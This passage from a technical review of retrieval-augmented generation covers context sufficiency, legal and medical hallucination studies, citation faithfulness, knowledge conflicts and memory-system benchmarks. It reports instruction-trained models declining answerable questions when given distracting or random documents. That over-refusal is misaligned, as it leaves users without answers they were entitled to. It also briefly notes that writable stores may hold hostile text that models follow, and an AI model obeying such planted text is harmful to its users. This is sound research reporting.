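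The definition does not require A′ to be true, so a program can apply it without being given the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. It labeled the context sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, a set about current facts that comes with hand-picked web pages, but for only 44.6% of those in MuSiQue.

The next table gives results for the 115 human-labelled cases, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without. Each cell lists the percentages of correct, declined and false answers.

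| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

When the context was insufficient, the models declined to answer only 50% to 62% of the questions, and three of the four gave false answers to more than a third. With sufficient context, GPT-4o and Claude had similar rates of correct answers but very different rates of false ones. These models date from 2024 and the sample is small, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

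On larger sets of questions, models often answered correctly without sufficient context. On MuSiQue, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 49.5% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient and 83.4% when it was sufficient. Sometimes the model could answer from its training. In other cases the text supplied one missing fact, or the question had only two possible answers and the model could guess correctly.

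A program that declined whenever the context was insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label s, which is 1 or 0, with the model's own estimate p that its answer is correct:

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁p + w₂s)).

The weights w were fitted to past answers. The program withholds an answer if P(false), the estimated probability that the answer is wrong, exceeds a threshold, which a developer can set low for medical questions and higher for casual ones. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this raised accuracy on the questions it answered by up to 10%, but it brought no improvement for Gemma on MuSiQue.

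Training a model to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue examples, changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that lacked sufficient context. After training, the model declined 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and its false answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

### Medicine

In medicine, retrieval has sometimes made answers slightly worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts graded the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with and without retrieved passages. With retrieval, the factuality of whole answers fell by 6.0% for GPT-4o and 1.0% for Llama 3.1.

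The experts also graded individual statements. When the models cited a relevant retrieved passage, 97.1% of GPT-4o's statements and 93.8% of Llama 3.1's were factual. Factuality was lower when they cited irrelevant passages, and lowest when they cited sources that the search had not returned. This suggests that the harm came from failing to find or select good passages. However, this comparison was not an experiment, and the statements that cited relevant passages may also have been easier to get right. Both models are from 2024, so newer ones may select passages better.

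### Commercial tools for legal research

Legal publishers have marketed retrieval as a way to stop AI tools from inventing cases. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters made similar claims for its products. Researchers at Stanford and Yale tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024).

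The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the test, so that they could not pick questions that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal training graded every answer. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with 85.4% of them on a sample of 48.

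Magesh and colleagues call an answer accurate if it is correct and cites valid support. They call it incomplete if the tool refuses to answer or gives correct information without a citation. They count it as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support what it says. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

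| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar overall error rates, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low because it gave so few complete answers. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, which often lacked the cases and statutes needed to answer a question. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

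GPT-4 without retrieval had a hallucination rate of 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool, at 33%, is the most direct comparison because it appears to have used GPT-4. But the two also had different instructions. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

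The tools also failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues found that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often after the search had found relevant cases. Many errors involved law that did not apply because it came from the wrong court or a later case had overruled it, and a search that compares only the wording of texts cannot detect either problem.

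Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gives more recent results for other products. In July 2025, the benchmarking company gave 200 questions from law firms to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. For the quality of their sources, the legal tools averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT. On an overall score that combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers scored 69%.

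All four products retrieved text, so the test compares private legal databases with the open web and does not measure the effect of retrieval itself. It also cannot show whether the Stanford study's tools have improved, because none of them took part. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions about the law of more than one jurisdiction than for questions about a single jurisdiction.

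### Citations that do not support the answer

A model without access to sources may cite a case or article that does not exist, which a reader can discover by looking it up. With retrieval, a model is more likely to cite a real source that does not support its claim, and a reader has to read the source to find the error. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for a rule about loan collateral when the court had held the opposite.

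*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count of these errors. The researchers gave 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten models from five companies, all with web search. They downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini compare 761,495 citations with the sentences they were attached to. For 30.6% of the citations, the sentence distorted the page or made a claim the page did not contain.

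The rate of bad citations ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model, with GPT-5 at 42.3%. Claude Sonnet's rate was only 13.1%, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one bad citation. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to an unsuitable type of page, such as a personal blog for a medical question, compared with 30.1% for Claude Haiku.

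These rates depend on an automatic judge, but it agreed well with human graders on samples of 200. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the cited pages. If a page changed after the model read it, a correct citation could also look wrong.

Walters and colleagues found far lower rates of unfaithful citations in their tests on recent facts. Luna gave unfaithful citations in 2.6% of answers with live search and 1.0% in the controlled test, while qwen3-8b reached 9.4%. Walters and colleagues counted a citation as unfaithful only when the page contradicted the value in the answer, whereas Seo and colleagues also counted claims missing from the page. The questions in the Walters tests also mostly had short answers, while forum questions call for long explanations with many claims to support.

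When Walters and colleagues asked for a fact with sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current ones. In one case, Luna said in August 2026 that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive and cited PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Luna had searched once and opened none of the 18 results.

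Even when a citation supports the answer, the model may not have used the source. It may have answered from trained knowledge and then attached a page that happens to agree. Walters and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jonas Wallat and colleagues, on one open model with altered documents, in which up to 57% of citations were attached this way. Citations can also be incomplete, as when the models tested by Banerjee and colleagues answered correctly but did not cite all the lines they needed.

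### Which questions gain and which lose

The effect of retrieval depends on how much the model already knows. Let k be the share of questions that it answers correctly on its own. If retrieval corrects a share g of the other questions and spoils a share l of the ones it knew, accuracy changes by

(1 − k)g − kl.

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, provide figures for g and l. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with a single document that was relevant, distracting (on a similar subject but unhelpful) or random. The last two columns of the table apply their figures to a model that knows 10% of the answers and one that knows 80%.

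| Document | Known answers spoiled (l) | Other questions corrected (g) | Change if k = 10% | Change if k = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 9.6% | 65.2% | +58 points | +5 points |
| Distracting | 91.5% | 0.7% | −9 points | −73 points |
| Random | 98.3% | 0% | −10 points | −79 points |

When given a distracting document, the model declined to answer 61.8% of the questions it could answer without one, and answered 29.7% incorrectly. It still answered 79.5% of them correctly in the version without instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction training therefore seems to have taught the model to decline when the document was unhelpful, even when it could have answered correctly without it.

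Losses this large are unlikely in practice, because a search normally returns several documents. Yeh and Li found that when one of several documents was relevant, the others had much less influence on the model's internal state.

Retrieval improves accuracy most for recent or private facts that a single passage states outright, because k is close to zero and g is high. The gain is small for well-known facts, even when the search works. In the table above, a relevant document adds only 5 points for a model that already answers 80% of the questions correctly. Retrieval also tends to help less with questions that need several facts, because the model may be unable to answer if the search misses one. In law and medicine, passages can resemble the question without applying to the case, which lowers g and raises l. False passages can also raise l, because the model may replace a correct answer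 with the false one.

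## When a retrieved document contradicts what the model learned in training

A knowledge conflict arises when text in the context contradicts what the model learned in training. Models usually give the context's answer if the context contains a single fluent document. They keep the trained answer more often if they have already given it, if other text in the context supports it, or if the user asks for it. None of these conditions depends on which answer is true, so a model can reject a correct update or accept a false one.

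### Two experiments with opposite results

Two older studies seem to disagree about how models handle a passage that contradicts their training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that the models in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) kept the trained answer about 47% of the time, while those in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the contrary passage about 96% of the time. Most of the difference seems to come from how the researchers made the passages.

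Longpre and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly with a passage, and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. For example, a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 now said that it declared war on Taiwan. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". The study measured this tendency with the memorisation ratio:

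M = kept / (kept + followed).

M is the percentage of replies that kept the original answer, out of those that gave either the original answer or the new one. One model had an M of 29.5% on questions from its own training set, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear in that set. On familiar questions, M rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, which had 11 billion weights.

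Xie and colleagues argue that swapping a name in a passage leaves clues that the passage is false. One of their altered passages described London as the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." They therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting each false answer. One of these cited a government website as proof that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, and placed the royal palace in Néma. With two such passages in the prompt, ChatGPT kept its trained answer for 3.7% of questions and GPT-4 for 8.9%.

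The same models mostly kept their answers when the passages had swapped names, so the age of the models cannot explain the whole difference. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller found similar results in a larger and more recent study, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). When they replaced a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points.

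Training also affects how much a model relies on retrieved passages. Longpre and colleagues trained models to answer from such passages, and those trained with worse search results relied more on memorized facts. If the passages often lack the answer, training rewards a model less for using them.

### Three situations in one study

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, published a test of five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, using 9,970 model calls. For each question, a program inserted a sentence with a false answer. For an obscure film directed by Gus Trikonis, for instance, the sentence named David Nutter as the director.

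The study compared three situations. In the first, the model received only the false sentence and the question. In the second, it answered without help and then received the sentence in the next turn. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model followed the false sentence.

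| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

Because the inserted sentences were false, a model that followed them answered incorrectly. Claude's 99.1% means that it gave a false answer to almost every question. A model that kept its trained answer could also be wrong, since the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document.

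An agent that searches before it answers is in the first situation, and one that answers and then checks is closer to the second. The drop between them may overstate the effect of having answered first, because only the second prompt also warned the models by introducing the sentence with "New source disagrees". Reminding a model of its earlier answer, without that warning, had little effect on some models. When a single message gave GPT-5.5 its earlier answer and then the false sentence, it still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time.

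The prompt's instruction had the largest effect. When told to rely only on the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely followed it. The percentages in the last column leave out replies that gave neither the false answer nor the model's earlier one, which made up about a third of Claude's replies and half of Gemini's, according to the study's breakdown. The instruction therefore prevented the false answer more reliably than it restored the trained one.

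### Well-known facts and the wording of the question

In the second situation, most models stuck to well-known facts more often than obscure ones. Jeripity Venkata measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the questions in the least popular third and 71.7% in the most popular third. When it was given only that sentence, popularity made almost no difference (100% and 98.7%).

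The study fitted a logistic regression to these results, which for each model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + β ln(v + 1).

Here p is the probability that the model follows the sentence, p / (1 − p) is the odds, and v is the number of page views. For Claude, β was about −0.39. If ln(v + 1) rises by 1, which means about 2.7 times as many views, the odds fall by about 32% (e^−0.39 ≈ 0.68).

A change in odds is different from a change in probability. Suppose Claude follows the sentence 95% of the time for an obscure subject, so the odds are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. For a subject with ten times as many views, the odds fall to 19 × 0.407 = 7.7, which is a probability of 89%. Another tenfold increase in views lowers the probability to 76%.

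Popularity has this effect in only some models. Fouilhé and colleagues tested false claims about capital cities and measured popularity by how often a country's name appears in ordinary text. In 17 of the 31 models, the trained answer was clearly more likely for common names. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. This may be because models trained on far more text also store rare facts well.

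How often a fact changes may matter more than how well known it is. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that altered passages easily persuaded models about facts that never change, but had less effect on facts that change regularly. Retrieval needs the opposite pattern, because developers often use it to update changing facts. Jeripity Venkata found no added effect from how often people edited the subject's Wikidata entry. But the questions covered mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the measure counted all edits to an entry, not just edits to the fact in question.

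The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of these factors. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a question-and-answer format with the opening "Of course, the capital of", which changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the answer it had learned in training by up to 95 percentage points. A rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will respond to another.

### When the context contains both answers

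A search often returns several passages, some of which may support the trained answer. Xie and colleagues varied how many passages supported that answer and how many contradicted it. The table shows M, the share of questions for which the model kept its trained answer, excluding replies of "uncertain".

| Passages for the trained answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
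| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 still kept its trained answer half the time when one passage supported that answer and two contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It could affect an agent that retrieves both an old record and its correction, if the old record agrees with what the model learned in training.

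ChatGPT also needed more evidence to change its answer than to keep it. Given one full passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, it chose the contrary answer for 56.7% of questions. When the researchers cut the contrary passage down to a bare answer, this fell to 18.8%. Cutting down the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. A model may therefore follow a longer outdated document instead of a short correction such as "The capital is now X."

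The order of the passages affected models differently. PaLM 2 kept its trained answer for 38.6% of questions when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came last, while ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models were consistently biased towards earlier evidence when passages contradicted each other. A program therefore cannot rely on putting the newest record last to make the model prefer it.

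### Which answer should win

Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that, across many conflicts, the document is right in a share d of cases and the trained answer in a share m. If each question has one correct answer, both cannot be right at once, so

d + m ≤ 1.

If the retrieved document is right on 80% of the questions where it contradicts the model's trained answer, and the trained answer is right on another 15%, a model that always follows the document would score 80% on those questions. One that always keeps its trained answer would score 15%, and one that always chose the right source would score the sum, 95%.

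In Jeripity Venkata's test, d was essentially zero because the program was written to select false answers, so the best policy was to ignore the document. In the test by Walters and colleagues on facts that had changed since training, the retrieved pages were usually right, so d was high and m was low. To choose a policy for a store, a developer needs an estimate of d for that store.

The model should usually follow the document on recent changes and private matters. For example, a team may deliberately keep using an old version of a software library, and the model should then write code for that version even if it learned a newer one. Following the document is also usually right when the user asks for a summary of a report or an answer from a contract, because they want to know what the text says. The trained answer deserves more weight when an anonymous web page contradicts a well-established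 fact. It may also be more current than an old instruction file for a coding agent. Unused retrieved rules are a separate problem from conflict, since a model can ignore a rule without believing anything that contradicts it.

If other people can write to a store, it can contain false or hostile text, which a model may follow as readily as a correct update.

Laboratory tests probably make conflicts between retrieved text and trained knowledge look more common than they are. Augenstein's group compared artificial passages with evidence collected from the web for checking claims. Conflicts were rare in the real evidence, and models rejected that evidence less often than tests with artificial passages would suggest. An agent's own store could differ from both, because much of it concerns things the model never saw in training.

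### What happens inside the model

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which pass on information from selected earlier tokens. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) scored how much each head contributed to the answer learned in training and to the answer in the context. They called the top 5% on the first score memory heads and the top 5% on the second context heads. On their account, a conflict arises where the model combines information from both groups. This suggested that switching off the memory heads would make the model favour the context, and that switching off the context heads would make it favour what it learned in training.

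Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the heads do not have such fixed roles. They picked four heads in Gemma 2B, a small model. When the context was a single false sentence, switching off any one of the four raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.11 to 0.18. When the context was a fluent false passage, switching off one of them lowered that probability by 0.13, and switching off another lowered it by 0.17.

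Combining helpful changes also gave unpredictable results. With a fluent false passage, the probability of the trained answer was 0.03 before any change. It rose to 0.12 when the researchers changed the most useful head and to 0.24 when they changed the top three, but fell to 0.14 when they changed the top ten. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so changing an early head can alter what a later head does.

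A simplified model with two layers shows how one head can serve both sources. The head has to divide its attention between a token to copy from the context and the subject of a fact it has memorised. It gives the trained answer if

e^C₂ × C₄ > e^C₁ × C₃,

and otherwise copies from the context. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the context's answer and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the copied answer and the memorised one. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training can produce such a head. It has no separate memory part that a developer could remove.

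A method called JuICE first selects attention heads that help across several kinds of conflict, then runs the model twice. It records the output of these heads in the first run and adds scaled copies of it in the second. Because the first run is undisturbed, changes to early heads do not distort the recorded output.

With fluent false passages, this method raised Gemma's rate of correct answers from 0.2% to 73.4%, averaged over six kinds of fact. A prompt that asked for the model's own knowledge reached 10.5%, and a single-run version of the method reached 52.7%. The same approach can make a model rely more on the context. On five tests where the context gave the desired answer, Gemma's average rose from 45.0% to 66.2%. However, a developer has to choose in advance whether to favour the context or the model's own knowledge, so the method cannot be used to determine which is right. It also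 requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies do not normally give users of their commercial models.

The choice between the document's answer and the trained answer shows up in the model's later layers. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the output of each layer into probabilities for the next word and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Yeh and Li found that when a model was given a relevant document, its internal state in the later layers moved back towards what it would be without one. They interpret this as trained knowledge regaining influence, which helps when the model learned the answer in training and limits how much retrieval can help when it did not.

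### Irrelevant text and answers the model already knew

A document can also stop a model from giving a correct answer that the document doesn't contradict. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models, when given context, did not use knowledge from their training in more than 60% of cases, even when the context was unrelated to the question.

Yeh and Li's experiments suggest that models retain what they learned in training even when a retrieved passage stops them from answering. Given a random passage, Gemma 3 27B failed to answer almost all of the questions it could otherwise answer. It declined 97.6% of the questions and gave very few false answers. The version without instruction training still answered 89.4% correctly. Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next-80B did better with random passages than the instruction-trained Gemma, but answered only 38.8% and 33.9% of the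 questions they could otherwise answer.

A single relevant document largely removed the problem. When the prompt contained one relevant and three random documents, the three models answered 87.7% to 93.6% of these questions correctly. They did about as well with all 20 documents the search returned, at 90.3% to 94.7%. The main danger is a search that finds nothing useful but returns its best matches anyway. A program could add nothing to the prompt when no chunk reaches a minimum score, though the minimum would have to be low enough to include useful text that scores poorly.

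Some models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer when the retrieved passage is irrelevant. Xie and colleagues gave models one irrelevant passage with each question, using questions the models already had a firm answer to from training. ChatGPT chose "uncertain" for 72.0% of the questions, while Llama 2 7B chose an answer taken from the passage for 92.4%. The test was multiple-choice and listed that answer as an option, which probably made the mistake more likely.

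Unrelated text can also change whether a model follows a document that contradicts its training. Fouilhé and colleagues placed 128 tokens about plant cells between a false claim and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, a small, older model, the share of false answers rose from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered the share by up to 28 percentage points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 in some Ministral models.

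### Labels, dates and training

A program can label a passage with its source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests such labels by attributing equally plausible claims to newspapers, governments or social media. In real evidence, the effect of the source is hard to separate from how the text is written. Augenstein reports that models made more use of text from fact-checking sites, probably because these sites discuss claims directly and assertively. Whether a text referred to outside sources had little connection with how much the models used it.

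An explicit warning has a larger measured effect. The prompt that told models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors cut the rate at which Claude followed false sentences to 7.6%. But Jeripity Venkata used only false sentences, so the experiment cannot show how many correct updates the warning would make a model reject. A developer could add the warning only to documents from untrusted sources, but would still have to test it on true documents.

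Dates help models handle facts that have changed. The clearest evidence is that BRIDGE was less accurate on changed facts when it did not sort retrieved blocks by date. Augenstein also found that models made more use of evidence published after the claim they were checking, but this is a correlation, and later evidence may also be more direct. A false document with a recent date could still mislead the model.

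Filtering answers by the model's confidence is unlikely to catch many false ones. In 91.3% of 1,000 sampled cases where Llama 2 7B followed a false passage, it gave the false answer a probability of at least 95%.

Training can more permanently change how a model weighs a passage against what it learned earlier. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to their training data, which made it about a quarter larger. M fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from the training set. With unaltered passages, the model's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on questions about news, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the questions it had trained on. This training teaches a model to follow whatever passage it receives, so it suits a store whose contents a developer has checked.

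*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to follow a passage. The model practises three tasks: answering without a passage, using a helpful passage, and giving the answer it learned in training despite a misleading passage. The last two tasks use the same prompt format, so the model itself, rather than a separate program, must judge from the question and the passage which source to use. It can do this only if the passage or its own knowledge reveals the error, which is unlikely for a well-written false statement about a private matter.

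Augenstein's group also compared techniques ranging from prompts to changes in the model's internal calculations, and found that none was clearly best. Larger models made better use of context on average, but a smaller model with the technique that suited it best could outperform them.

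## Dedicated memory systems compared with plain retrieval

Plain retrieval stores an agent's past conversations word for word. In a dedicated memory system, a language model rewrites them as facts, summaries or lessons, so that a search returns less text and new information can replace old. On tests made up of questions about past conversations, a simple retrieval program has roughly matched more elaborate systems. On a harder test, in which agents complete tasks over several sessions, searching the original text worked slightly better than searching rewritten memories, but agents failed most tasks with either method.

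### What each design writes and reads back

Mem0, a commercial memory service with an open-source version, stores individual facts from conversations between a user and an assistant (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). A language model receives each exchange, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation, and extracts the facts worth keeping. For each new fact, the program finds the ten most similar stored facts, and the model then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or does nothing. When the user asks a question, an embedding search returns the stored facts closest to it.

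The model can choose the wrong operation. Suppose the store contains "Maya takes the train to work". If Maya drives instead, the model should replace that fact. If she takes the bus on Fridays, it should add a second fact, because both are true. A mistaken deletion loses information permanently. The company Mem0 released a new algorithm in April 2026 that only adds facts, according to its documentation (Mem0, 2026). Old facts stay in the store, and the search uses dates to help rank them.

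LangMem, a library from the software company LangChain, also extracts separate items, and developers can choose their format. Liu and colleagues had it record each item's content, the evidence for it and its kind, such as a preference or a project constraint.

Other systems summarise whole sessions. BRIDGE writes one note for each block of conversation, and the model that writes it also receives the ten previous notes. BRIDGE keeps the original text as well, while most systems that condense conversations keep only the condensed version.

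MemGPT, now called Letta, is based on how operating systems move data between a computer's small working memory and its larger disk. The prompt serves as the working memory, and the model calls functions to move information between it and an outside store.

Some systems add a reflection pass, in which a model reviews stored experience and writes more general conclusions. One such system, ReasoningBank, stores lessons about how to do tasks. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a search task about a Ghanaian doctor, where it supplied advice such as using several clues to identify a historical figure. That advice may apply to other searches, but an agent still needs the doctor's name if its next step depends on it.

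### One conversation in two stores

Liu and colleagues' rate-limiting scenario shows how two of these designs handle the same conversation. The user mentions the rule about rate limiting while dictating an incident timeline in which the first alert came at 10:14 and server errors had climbed by 10:18.

LangMem stores the remark as a separate item, labelled as a project constraint. BRIDGE writes a note about the whole session, in which the remark is one phrase in an account of the incident. When the user later asks for a password-reset endpoint, both systems retrieve the remark. LangMem gives the model a short list of labelled items, while BRIDGE gives it ten blocks, and the one containing the remark appears only as a note.

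BRIDGE would suit a question about the time of the first alert because it still has the timeline word for word. LangMem could answer only if the model had chosen to store that time. The rule is easier to notice in LangMem's list, and models applied such rules more often with LangMem than with BRIDGE.

The systems also differ in how much text they pass to the model. In Liu and colleagues' scenarios, the full history averaged about 6,900 tokens. Mem0 passed the model about 600, LangMem 1,400, Graphiti 3,200 and BRIDGE 3,800. Storing the sessions and answering took a median of 96 seconds with LangMem, 115 with BRIDGE, 128 with Mem0 and 366 with Graphiti, which builds a graph with dates.

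### What the recall benchmarks ask

Three benchmarks dominate recent comparisons.

| | LongMemEval-S | BEAM | EverMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | One user and an assistant | One user and an assistant | Work chats among several people and groups |
| Length of history | About 110,000 tokens | About 100,000 to 10 million tokens | About 1 million tokens per project |
| Questions | 500 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
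| Question types | 6 | 10 | 9 |

The questions in LongMemEval-S cover what the user or the assistant said in one session, the user's preferences, facts spread over several sessions, facts that changed, and the timing of events.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark that tests ten abilities. These include summarising, putting events in order, resolving contradictions, declining to answer when the history lacks the information, and following instructions and preferences from earlier in the conversation.

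*Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026) introduced EverMemBench, which covers five work projects. Of its nine question types, three test recall, three test how well a model answers in keeping with a person's style, skills and role, and three concern rules, such as whether a new instruction conflicts with a stored one. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) warns that a single score on this benchmark can mix retrieval, reasoning, rule application and imitation of a person.

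A language model grades the answers on all three benchmarks. LongMemEval-S and EverMemBench report the percentage of correct answers, while BEAM reports an average score between 0 and 1 across the ten abilities it tests. People who build benchmarks often build memory systems too. The BEAM team developed LIGHT, and several members of the EverMemBench team developed EverMemOS.

### A minimal system against richer ones

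Liu and colleagues built BRIDGE as a baseline that any richer system should beat. It makes one model call to store each block and one to answer each question, with no step for replacing outdated facts, no reflection and no graph. In November 2026, they compared it with the best memory systems for which they had published scores.

| Benchmark | Answering model | BRIDGE | Best other memory system |
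|---|---|---|---|
| BEAM, shortest histories | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.370 | LIGHT, 0.345 |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4o | 84.6% | EmergenceMem, 86.0% |
| EverMemBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.4% | MemOS, about 42.7% |
| EverMemBench | Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6% | MemOS, about 59.3% |

BRIDGE used about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens per question, 17 to 154 times fewer than the full history. Liu and colleagues ran BRIDGE themselves but did not rerun the other systems, so although the answering models match, the amount of retrieved text and other settings may differ.

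BRIDGE's lead on BEAM comes entirely from questions about the order of events, where it scored 0.447 and LIGHT scored 0.075. Those two scores come from different grading methods, and the one used for LIGHT gives even correct answers only about 0.7. Without these questions, LIGHT leads by 0.375 to 0.360. BRIDGE's overall lead and LIGHT's lead without these questions are both small enough to be chance, so the two systems are best treated as tied.

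The 1.4-point gap on LongMemEval-S is also within the margin of error. The choice of model matters more. When Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the notes and answered the questions, BRIDGE's score rose from 84.6% to 90.9% with no change to its design.

On EverMemBench, BRIDGE's lead over MemOS is too large to be due to chance. But with Gemini 3 Flash, BRIDGE scored 7.1 points lower than the same model reading the full history. The published memory systems scored 13 to 20 points lower than full-history reading. With both answering models, BRIDGE did worse than MemOS on questions about linked facts and time.

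Liu and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks cannot distinguish between memory designs. If a system without updates, reflection or a graph scores as well as systems with them, the scores are not evidence that those features help. But when they tested whether agents applied rules or copied patterns from past work, LangMem and BRIDGE differed by more than 30 points, in opposite directions.

Averages can also hide large differences between question types within a benchmark. When BRIDGE searched EverMemBench by word matching alone, its score rose by 22 points on questions about revised rules and 11 points on questions about single facts. It fell by about 5 points on each of three other question types, and the overall score rose by less than 2 points.

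The conclusion is too strong for EverMemBench, which distinguished BRIDGE from MemOS. The results better support the narrower claim that the extra features have not yet shown enough benefit on these tests to justify including them. Removing these features one at a time from a system that has them would test this more directly.

Some developers of richer systems reported better results before BRIDGE appeared. *RippleMem* (2026), published in August, describes a graph memory that did best on seven of EverMemBench's nine question types in its developers' own test, ahead of Mem0, Zep, MemOS and others. The test did not include BRIDGE, so it is unclear whether the graph memory would beat a simple system with the same answering model.

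### Scores that companies publish about their own products

Chhikara and colleagues, who work at Mem0, compared their product with its competitors on LoCoMo, an older benchmark whose conversations average only 26,000 tokens. A model graded the answers.

| Method | Score | Tokens given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 72.9% | 26,031 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 68.4% | 3,616 |
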